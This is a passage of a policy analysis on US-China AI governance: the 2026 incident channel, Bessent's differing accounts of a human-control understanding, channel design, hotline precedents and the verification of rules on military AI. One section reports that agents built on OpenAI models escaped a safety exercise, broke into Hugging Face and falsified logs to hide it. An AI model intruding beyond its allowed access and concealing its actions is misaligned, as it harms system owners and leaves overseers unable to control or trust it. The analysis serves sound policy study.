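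The two countries discussed AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They considered an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, adds that they signed nothing on guardrails. Yet in July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian told reporters that China was ready to carry out the leaders' "important consensus" on AI, Beijing News reported. The content of that consensus is unclear, since the dialogue did not yet exist.

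### The September texts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng set up the dialogue during trade talks that began in New York on 20 September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he said later sessions could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

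China's Commerce Ministry described the dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, and said that Bessent and He had already held the first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). This arrangement assigns the AI talks to two senior officials who meet often and can reach their presidents. But a tariff dispute could interrupt talks about safety, and trade negotiators may not be the best people to judge whether an intrusion came from a faulty AI agent or a deliberate attack.

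The governments announced the results separately. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| Point | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
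| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, CCTV News reported, and the Chinese text kept "AI". The different wording should cause little trouble as long as both governments mean the same technology.

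The more important details are missing from both texts, which do not define an incident, name an office to contact or set a deadline for a warning or a reply. They also leave open whether the channel covers weapons, so it is unclear whether an autonomous vessel malfunctioning near a rival's fleet would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

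Trump and Xi wanted different things from the summit. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to Xinhua's account of their talks, he also said the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. This was a milder version of the complaint about American restrictions that Chinese officials had made in Geneva.

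### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Trump and Xi then met on 19 November, and three different accounts of what they said about AI came out within about a day.

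The Chinese account came first, in a Xinhua report that Xi had called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report did not mention military decisions. It quoted Trump as wanting closer cooperation on subjects including "super intelligence", while Xi's remarks used the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

Trump described joint guardrails in general terms. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited by Mint. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Trump may see these positions as consistent if he wants rules agreed between the two countries but rejects rules from an international body.

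Only Bessent described an agreement on military decisions, in a television interview on 20 November. The Straits Times quotes him describing it in three ways that differ in scope.

| Bessent's wording | What it would cover if taken literally |
|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Each target that a drone selects |
| No autonomy for "major military actions" | A large attack, but perhaps not a single drone's strike |
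| No "major military operation" launched without a human | The order to begin, and nothing after it |

Suppose a general approves an offensive and 500 drones then choose their own targets for three days. The first wording would forbid this, the second would forbid it only if one drone's strike counts as "major", and the third would allow it. Even the first wording is looser than requiring a human in the loop, since a person can be involved in a decision without having to approve it. The third would require almost no change in either military, because a commander already orders every planned offensive.

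China does not appear to have confirmed any of these wordings, and no public text contains the understanding. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, since Xi had accepted at Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and repeated the general principle at Shenzhen. But nobody can hold China to an understanding that only an American official has described. According to Xinhua, the two governments agreed at Shenzhen to draw up an action plan on strategic stability, which could include an agreed text.

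It is also unclear whether the dialogue met as promised by the end of November, the deadline China's Commerce Ministry had set. The Korea Times said the promised exchange probably meant the meeting between Trump and Xi, which took place. If the governments meant a separate session led by Bessent and He, neither appears to have announced one by early December. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the summit that the two sides still had to settle the channel's details. Trump and Xi could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

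### What the escaped agents showed

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems without any government ordering them to. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

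Neither case involved China, but both show why a government might need to explain an intrusion quickly. If the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, investigators there would have found traffic from American data centres and altered logs, which are also signs of a deliberate operation. Washington could have quickly told them that a company's test had gone wrong and how to block the agents.

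The American government might not have known in time to send it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. A channel that depends on the developer recognising its own agent could therefore be a week late.

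### Designing the channel

A workable channel needs six parts, and the first two are the most difficult. Each government must learn of an incident before it can warn the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home.

Neither country has quite the right rule for reporting an AI agent's escape. China's one-hour deadline applies to facilities that suffer an incident, and its binding rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public. Its newest AI safety framework lists models that break out of test environments as a risk but is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A Chinese company testing an agent privately may therefore have no clear duty to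 report its escape. In the United States, a California law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report certain critical incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Both periods are too long for the report to serve as a warning. A better rule would require a developer to tell its government within an hour of losing control of an agent, even if the cause is still unknown. Hospitals and utilities would also have to report unexplained intrusions, since the developer may be the last to learn of the escape.

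The two countries also need to decide how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Triolo suggests that they could send a message when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold gives earlier warning but could overwhelm staff with trivial cases, while Chan's might delay a warning until patients are already in danger.

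A combined rule would work better, under which each government could send a warning if an agent enters a system in the other country that people's safety depends on, or if the developer cannot stop an agent that is loose on the other country's networks. An agent that enters a shop's website and leaves a minute later would not require a warning. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Technical staff should handle most incidents, because presidents will stop reading warnings if they receive them frequently.

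Each country would therefore need a desk with engineers and interpreters on duty day and night. Triolo suggests placing these desks in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CISA and CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, could also host them because they already handle ordinary cyberattacks. If Bessent and He stay in charge of the dialogue, they should not have to approve each message.

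The message must help the receiver stop the harm without revealing much else. It could give the time of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used, what the agent was doing and how to block it. It should state whether the sender's government ordered the operation. The sender can leave out the model's design and the methods that detected the agent. Disclosing the software flaw that let the agent in is riskier, because the receiver could use the flaw to attack other hospitals. In most cases the sender could tell the software's maker first and give the other government only the means to block the agent.

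The receiving desk should acknowledge the message within 15 minutes. Officials may hesitate to reply if a reply could look like agreement, so the governments should decide beforehand that an acknowledgement confirms only receipt. A second message within a day could correct the first, and a written report could follow within a month. The two desks should also exchange test messages every week so that they discover any fault in the line before an emergency.

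### A hospital in Chengdu

Suppose an American company tests an AI agent on a copy of a hospital's network but misconfigures the test, and the agent reaches the internet. It enters the network of a real hospital in Chengdu and locks the system that schedules operations. The times below are invented.

| Chengdu time | With a channel | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent enters the hospital's network | The same |
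| 02:40 | The scheduling system fails, and the hospital reports it | The same |
| 03:10 | The company stops the agent and tells its government | The company stops the agent and begins a private investigation |
| 03:50 | The American desk sends a warning | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to an American data centre |
| 04:05 | The Chinese desk acknowledges it | Security officials suspect an American attack |
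| 05:00 | The hospital blocks the addresses and restores its system | Other hospitals disconnect from shared networks as a precaution |

The warning arrives too late to prevent the failure, but it can shorten the disruption and give Chinese officials another explanation before they decide how to respond. They can also check part of it. If the warning gives 03:10 as the time the company stopped the agent, the hospital's own records should show the traffic ending then. A match would support the American account but not prove it, because a deliberate attacker could also stop at an agreed time.

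A power grid operator would have less time to respond. An agent that opened breakers could black out a district within seconds, so the operator would have to rely on its own failsafes, and the channel would serve mainly to prevent retaliation. But if a Chinese company's agent disrupted a Texas utility, American officials who remember Volt Typhoon would have good reason to doubt a message calling it an accident.

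A government could use the channel to disguise a real attack as an accident. Doing this repeatedly would be harder, because a series of convenient accidents in the follow-up reports would look suspicious. Investigators could also expose the lie if they later recovered the agent's instructions. Neither safeguard would help much in the first few hours after an attack.

### The hotline and the agreement at sea

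The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that messages between their leaders could take hours to arrive. It was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which reduced the risk of a hasty or misheard remark. Operators tested the link every hour.

Leaders first used the Moscow-Washington hotline in a major crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards it to investigate. Soviet officers could see the aircraft but not their purpose, so the message removed a specific cause of misreading. An AI warning would do the same. The precedent supports written messages and constant testing, but it is a weaker guide to staffing, because the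 two governments built the hotline for their leaders and most AI incidents would not need a leader's attention.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a closer model for routine cases. American and Soviet ships had been manoeuvring dangerously close to one another, and some had collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to aim weapons at passing ships in simulated attacks, and to warn of dangerous exercises. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers met every year to review them. These meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan damaged relations elsewhere.

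It seems to have succeeded largely because naval officers on both sides faced the same danger and discussed it without much publicity. Engineers at two technical desks might develop a similar working relationship. But the navies also had rules of behaviour for judging incidents, and the channel of September 2026 has none. A captain can also usually see which ship came too close, while an investigator may need weeks to find out who launched an AI agent.

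In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed adapting the naval agreement to autonomous systems. Their autonomous incidents agreement would set rules for how military machines behave near one another, which could help officers interpret, for example, a drone ship's sudden turn towards their vessel. They also suggested marking autonomous systems so the other side can recognise them, and declaring some areas off limits to them. These ideas would fill a gap in the September channel, which provides a way to talk about an incident but doesn't set a standard of normal behaviour. They suit ships and aircraft better than software agents, which can cross a border unseen.

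### Calls that nobody took

American officials have complained more often about China not answering their calls than about having no direct line. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. After the collision, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, called Chinese officials for hours, but they did not answer.

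In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The two militaries had had a telephone link for about 15 years, but China refused. Its defence ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

The two failures probably had different causes. In 2001, Chinese officials may not have been allowed to say anything until their leaders settled on a position. A routine acknowledgement would help in such a case, because the duty officer could confirm receipt without discussing blame. In 2023, the refusal was a political message, and no technical design can prevent a deliberate refusal. Many Chinese strategists also suspect that crisis hotlines encourage American forces to operate close to China by making such operations seem safer.

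China would have more reason to read an AI warning than it had to take those calls, even if it declined to reply. Austin wanted to discuss something that China resented, whereas the American desk in the hospital case would be offering information that Chinese doctors needed. The line is more likely to fail when the harmed country asks a question. If the United States asks whether an agent in a Texas utility belongs to a Chinese company, China may stay silent because it does not know, because it knows and does not want to say, or because it wants to delay. The agreement could require at least an interim answer within a few hours, even if that answer is only "we do not know yet", so that silence would breach the agreement.

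Triolo expects the channel could remain useful in tense periods if it protects sensitive information well enough. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, is more cautious. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, although he values dialogue as a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting forces. The history of unanswered calls supports McGuire's caution about any promise that depends on goodwill during a crisis. That history is a weaker objection to a technical desk that exchanges messages every week, because silence would be unusual and easy to notice.

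Unofficial meetings have already done some of the groundwork. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security since 2019, and participants have worked on a shared glossary that could help settle what "incident" means. In a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists meeting in Venice in September 2024 called for national authorities to cooperate on incident reporting and emergency plans. These groups cannot commit either government or exchange secret information, but they could run the Chengdu case as an exercise, with engineers from both countries at the two desks, to see which part of the message people misunderstand first.

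## Verifying a joint rule on deployed AI

An armed drone looks the same whether an officer must approve each shot or its software can fire alone. Similarly, an operator may sit at the desk in a grid control room whether or not the software needs approval to act. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points out that outsiders may be able to see a vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. Even an inspector who reads the algorithm learns only what the machine runs that day, since its owner can update the whole fleet's software overnight.

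Limits on missiles were easier to verify than a rule on deployed AI would be. In 1972 the SALT I agreement froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles, and each country could photograph the other's silos from satellites. A new silo took long enough to build for the other side to notice and respond. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) recounts that Paul Nitze, a senior American arms-control official, considered verification effective if it detected a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the cheat any benefit. If a country changed its drones' software an hour before an attack, no inspection could give the other side enough warning.

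### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money. A country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this would also show its rival what to attack. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring country gains a military advantage.

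Their model shows how much detection a deal needs. If future gains count as much as present ones, a country tempted to cheat will keep the deal when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheat can lose if the deal ends, G is the gain from successful arming, and k is the cost of trying. The cheat loses S even if it succeeds, because in the model everyone then learns of the new weapon.

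Suppose, using made-up numbers, that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a round of cheating has a 10 percent chance of success, the rival must detect at least a third of attempts. If the chance is 20 percent, the rival must detect about 88 percent, and if k is also 0, it must detect them all. If inspections able to detect more than 60 percent of attempts would expose too many secrets, the two countries could make a deal about the slower weapon but not about the faster one. A software change is quick and cheap, so it belongs with the harder cases.

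| System | What an inspector would need to see | What else this would reveal | Severity of the trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid controller | Control software, safe limits and manual override | Which equipment to attack to cause a blackout | High at a live site, lower on a test copy |
| Vehicle fleet | Behaviour on the road and crash records | Trade secrets and passengers' movements | Low |
| Armed drone | The link between the targeting software, the weapon and the control station | Weak sensors and resistance to jamming | High |
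| NC3 | Warning software and the path of a launch order | How to blind the warning system or block retaliation | Probably too high for any inspection |

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse in a country that controls its press and keeps the relevant sites under military control, because inspectors there would learn more that was not already public. China would therefore probably resist inspection more than the United States would, as the Soviet Union did.

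A country can refuse to admit inspectors without being guilty of cheating. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that protected him, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and Saddam feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman believe that this dispute contributed to the 2003 war. A country would have an equally good reason to close its nuclear command centres to inspectors, whether or not it had given software too much authority.

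### Six ways to check a system in use

| Method | What it can prove | Secrets it exposes | How a cheat could defeat it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests and incident data | How a system behaved in known cases | Few | Leave out failures or tune the software for the test | For cars, but not for weapons |
| On-site demonstration | That one machine waits for a command | Some design details | Show inspectors a special version | For missiles under past treaties, but not for military AI |
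| Signed software records | That code matches an earlier copy | The timing of updates, but not the code | Run different code from the copy that inspectors check | In ordinary computing, but not between rival armies |
| Tamper-evident approval logs | That someone entered an approval before an attack | The pace of operations | Automate the approvals or use unlogged weapons | The technique exists, but no joint system does |
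| Neutral laboratory | That a sample passes an agreed test | Anything the laboratory fails to protect | Submit a special sample | For civilian products |
| Intelligence collection | That a violation took place, if a source finds it | Whatever the spies can reach | Hide the evidence or plant false evidence | Yes |

Public data work best when many people can see a failure. If a robotaxi company left stalled cars out of its reports, residents' videos and police records could expose the omission without anyone needing the company's source code. Battlefield data are much weaker evidence, because the country that fired usually holds the records and outsiders can rarely check them.

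For on-site demonstrations, Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the parts of a weapon that control firing. The army could keep a drone's navigation and fuel systems sealed but would open the system that releases weapons to an inspector. A small program between them, called a checkpoint, could accept target coordinates from the sealed software but would block any command to fire that did not come from the operator. The inspector would read the checkpoint's code and trace every route by which a command could reach the weapon. If any route began in a sealed part, the inspector would have to assume that AI could use it.

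The inspector would also have to examine the ground control station, since software there could send the command as if it were the operator. Mittelsteadt accepts that many current systems do not divide neatly into such parts, so armies would have to redesign them over many years. Inspectors could instead look for specialised AI chips near the weapon-release system, but a small drone can run AI on an ordinary processor.

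Signed software records rely on a hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the code. An inspector can therefore record the hash of a drone's software and check months later whether the code has changed, without keeping a copy of it. A digital signature adds proof of who made the record.

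A changed hash does not show whether the change mattered. Militaries often patch their software, and Lamberth and Scharre warn that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could look like a violation. A trusted device must also read the code that is actually running, and the one Mittelsteadt describes is still theoretical. He also suggests a sensor that would recognise the faint radiation a processor emits as it runs approved code. In one study, researchers used this method to detect malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But ageing chips can alter the signal, and so can radar jammers, which an armed drone is likely to encounter.

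An approval log becomes tamper-evident if each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, because anyone who alters an old entry must also alter every later one. An army could give its rival only the latest hash each day, which would reveal nothing about its operations but would let the rival tell if the army later rewrote its records. The rival still could not tell whether an entry was true when it was made, since a script could have given the approval instead of an officer.

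A neutral laboratory could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a system complied. But both countries would have to believe that the laboratory was impartial and that the other had not infiltrated it, which is hard after Iraq. Commercial testing tools may help with civilian products, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks they are unlikely to provide the security that states demand in arms control.

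Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission, and SALT I relied on them. An intercepted order might show that a unit had switched off human approval. Drones' behaviour can also provide evidence, for example if they keep choosing new targets while jamming blocks every link to their operators. But a government that publishes its evidence may reveal how it got it.

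### Checks on training runs

Much recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It describes six layers of checks. Three would use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three would rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

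Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that cheats could get around the hardware until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper has not had formal peer review, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also lists tamper-proof hardware that protects secrets as a subject for future research.

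A drone may need only one chip, so checks on large data centres would miss it. Those checks might cover a military planning system that served thousands of officers from a large data centre, but they would show only which model ran, not whether the officers questioned its advice. Whistleblowers are more useful for fielded weapons, because a technician may know that a unit has disabled a weapon's approval step. But far fewer people need to know about a software setting than about a secret data centre, so it is less likely that one of them will speak up.

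Better monitoring can also make agreement harder. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a US-China agreement to declare large training runs. As AI gets better at analysing data, harmless-looking reports can reveal more secrets, so the inspected country shares less. The other country then doubts it more and demands more access. The same could happen with drones, since even a daily count of approvals might reveal that a base was preparing an offensive. Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected country check exactly what the other has collected and kept, but concedes that nobody knows whether they would withstand a hostile state.

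### Missiles and microbes

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best precedent for intrusive inspection. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of at night, so each side needed inspectors on the ground. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

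Negotiators solved the problem by limiting what inspectors could see. The United States proposed continuous access to one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both governments accepted the risk that some cheating might go undetected. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

Sensors can recognise a missile by its size and shape, but they cannot detect whether a weapon has permission to fire without approval. Negotiators could copy a different feature of the treaty, which banned missiles by range whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones. Inspectors could check that rule much more easily, but few armies would now give up all their small armed drones to get rid of the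 autonomous ones.

Verifying a ban on biological weapons is closer to the problem of verifying software. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no standing inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Daley notes that governments had disagreed about commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, but the technology made these disputes harder to settle, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

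*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how this overlap between civilian and military uses affects arms control. Daley draws on it to place training clusters between missile silos and fermenters, because a large cluster is visible but can do many kinds of work. By the same reasoning, a drone's software is closer to the fermenter, because it is hard to see from outside and an army can use the same navigation code in permitted and prohibited weapons.

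Inspectors can also miss what a country does not declare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that an earlier system of international nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, others discovered the programme or the country abandoned it before building a nuclear weapon. But a bomb takes years to build, whereas an army could install prohibited software on an undeclared drone in minutes.

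### Inspecting a rule on human approval

TechRadar notes that neither government has said what counts as "major" under the Shenzhen understanding or how much human participation is enough. Suppose the two countries agreed that a person must approve every major attack, and defined the terms as follows.

| Term | Possible definition | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Person | An officer with the training and authority to refuse, using their own login | Approval by a script or by a clerk who must always agree |
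| Approve | A deliberate act that names the targets and area and expires after an hour, following a check of evidence from outside the system; no answer means no attack | One order that lets drones choose targets for three days |
| Major | Any strike on the other country's territory or nuclear forces, or 20 or more weapons used within 24 hours in an area 50 kilometres wide | Splitting one large attack into many small ones |

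The thresholds are invented. Negotiators would have to exempt missile defences that must fire within seconds. Suppose one country declares 2,000 armed drones and lets inspectors examine 60 chosen at random, along with their control stations and approval logs.

| Question | What the inspectors could establish |
|---|---|
| Can this drone fire without a command from its operator? | Yes or no for that day, if the army has opened the relevant parts |
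| Do the other declared drones run the same code? | A probability, based on the sample |
| Did someone enter an approval before a known attack? | Yes or no, if the log is complete |
| Was it the authorised officer? | Only partly, because people can share logins |
| Did the officer consider the evidence? | No, though very short reviews would be suspicious |
| Does the country have undeclared drones? | No |
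| Will the code be the same next week? | No |

If 100 of the 2,000 drones had altered software, the sample would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only ten did, the chance would fall to about 26 percent. The army could also restore the approved software before the inspectors arrived, so surprise would matter as much as sample size. But armies would resist surprise visits to drone bases more than any other kind of visit.

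Statistics cannot settle how many inspections are enough. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about acceptable risk. The two sides could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

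Armies would be least likely to admit inspectors during a war, when the rule would matter most. Compliance would then depend on each side's fear that if it broke the rule, the other would too. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states, in which a violation of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Even an accident can end mutual restraint. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany then began the Blitz. A drone that attacked outside its approved area could have a similar effect, even if every peacetime inspection had gone well.

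### Rules that need no inspectors

Some rules are easy to monitor because violations happen in public. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily find it in a shipyard. The same governments failed to agree on limits for military aircraft, partly because civilian factories could switch to making them.

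Rules like those Horowitz and Scharre proposed for autonomous military ships are closer to the warship case. If the United States and China agreed on a minimum distance from other vessels, the crew of a threatened ship could record a violation on radar without knowing anything about the other vessel's software. A software update could change how the vessel behaved, but the next violation would be just as visible. A rule that robotaxis must clear the road after losing their connection would be similarly easy to check, as would a duty to send weekly test messages on the incident channel.

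A country may also follow a rule because breaking it would put the country itself in danger. Neither president has much reason to let software start a nuclear war, and each grid operator wants a controller that fails safely. A joint statement can still help by settling what each side expects, even if nobody can verify compliance. This reasoning is weaker if a government fears that a surprise attack would kill its leaders, since an automatic launch system might then look like protection.

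Violations of a rule requiring human approval for each drone strike are hard to see, and an army gains by breaking it because its drones can then keep attacking when jamming cuts them off from their operators. The United States and China could more easily keep a narrower rule barring armed autonomous vessels from agreed areas near each other's coasts, since each could watch those waters with its own ships, aircraft and satellites.

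## The arguments for and against joint US-China regulation

The United States and China could verify compliance with a rule that kept armed autonomous vessels out of agreed waters, but neither country will accept such a rule unless it expects to be better off. Supporters of joint rules think both countries would gain from fewer accidents. American opponents think China would gain more or would cheat, and Chinese officials suspect that American proposals are meant to keep China behind.

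### The case for cooperation

American and Chinese companies are putting similar machine-learning software into power grids, cars and telephone networks, so the two countries will probably have similar accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes four serious grid failures a year in each country. Two of the four could also happen on the other country's equipment, and a full report would let engineers there prevent one of them. By exchanging reports, each country would avoid one serious failure a year. The exchange would require little trust, because engineers can test a reported fault on their own equipment.

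Fear of an accidental war gives the two governments another reason to cooperate. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison look to the Cold War for guidance. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union found "islands of shared interests" while each was still seeking nuclear superiority. The two superpowers stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout, and informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance.

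Other countries also use American and Chinese products together. A Gulf city, for example, can run Chinese robotaxis alongside American software. If the American and Chinese safety rules are incompatible, the city's regulator must choose one set or test everything twice.

Kissinger and Allison argue that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most advanced models. If both required the same safeguard, few customers could buy a leading model without it. The argument is weaker for the use of AI than for its training, since Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Turkey also build armed drones.

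The two men sought limits on the most dangerous advances and uses of AI. They did not expect either country to give up AI altogether because, they wrote, no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival would use to threaten its survival. They wanted the limits in place before governments built AI into their security systems, but by late 2026 both militaries were already doing so. Kissinger had been more doubtful in 2019, when he said that "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019).

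More recent supporters have made more modest proposals. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were hindering joint work on AI's dangers.

### A two-player example

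Suppose each country must decide whether to deploy a risky system, such as drones that choose their own targets. The table gives one country's payoff in two versions of the problem, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4 | 0 |
| We deploy | 3 or 5, depending on the version | 2 |

If deploying alone pays 3, both countries do best by restraining together. The advantage over the rival might not make up for the danger of an accident. But a country that restrains while its rival deploys gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, our own restraint is worthwhile when:

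4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* ≥ 2/3, so we should show restraint if the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Game theorists call this problem a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

If deploying alone pays 5, the condition becomes 4*p* ≥ 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). This requires *p* to be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. As in the earlier weapons example, deploying is then better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

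Detection can make an agreement hold even in this harder case. Suppose that the rival complies unless it discovers cheating, which happens with probability *d*, and that it then deploys too, leaving both countries with 2. Cheating yields 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, while compliance yields 4, so a detection chance of one-third is enough to remove the gain from cheating.

But this assumes that the country is certain its rival will comply. If it has doubts, and would detect the rival's cheating with the same probability, its confidence that the rival will comply must be at least 2(1 − *d*) / (1 + *d*).

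| Chance of detecting a cheat | How likely the rival's compliance must be |
|---|---|
| One-third | Certain |
| One-half | 67% |
| Two-thirds | 40% |
| 90% | 11% |

Researchers disagree about which version describes AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. They say even the winner would risk war, loss of control of the AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. They also expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which helps verification. The software in a drone or a grid controller is much harder to distinguish, so this part of their argument does not apply to AI in use.

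*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses for safety loses. This result follows from a formula that counts only capability and gives no credit for avoiding accidents. If the multiple is one and the two countries are equally capable, joint restraint and joint deployment are both worth zero.

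Whether joint regulation can work may also depend on the kind of rule. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination problem, in which both sides mainly need to choose the same rule. Negotiators can change the payoffs. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement is more stable if the first country to break it gains little and the agreement greatly reduces the risk of a catastrophe for both.

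The two-player example assumes that each government acts as one person, knows the payoffs and chooses once. In practice, a president may gain from a safer world but lose votes for appearing weak, and a general may want the weapon whatever the rival does. Repeated dealings can help, since a country that cheats today may lose later agreements. But monitoring can lead to false accusations, and each could end the agreement. If the chance of a false accusation is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40 percent.

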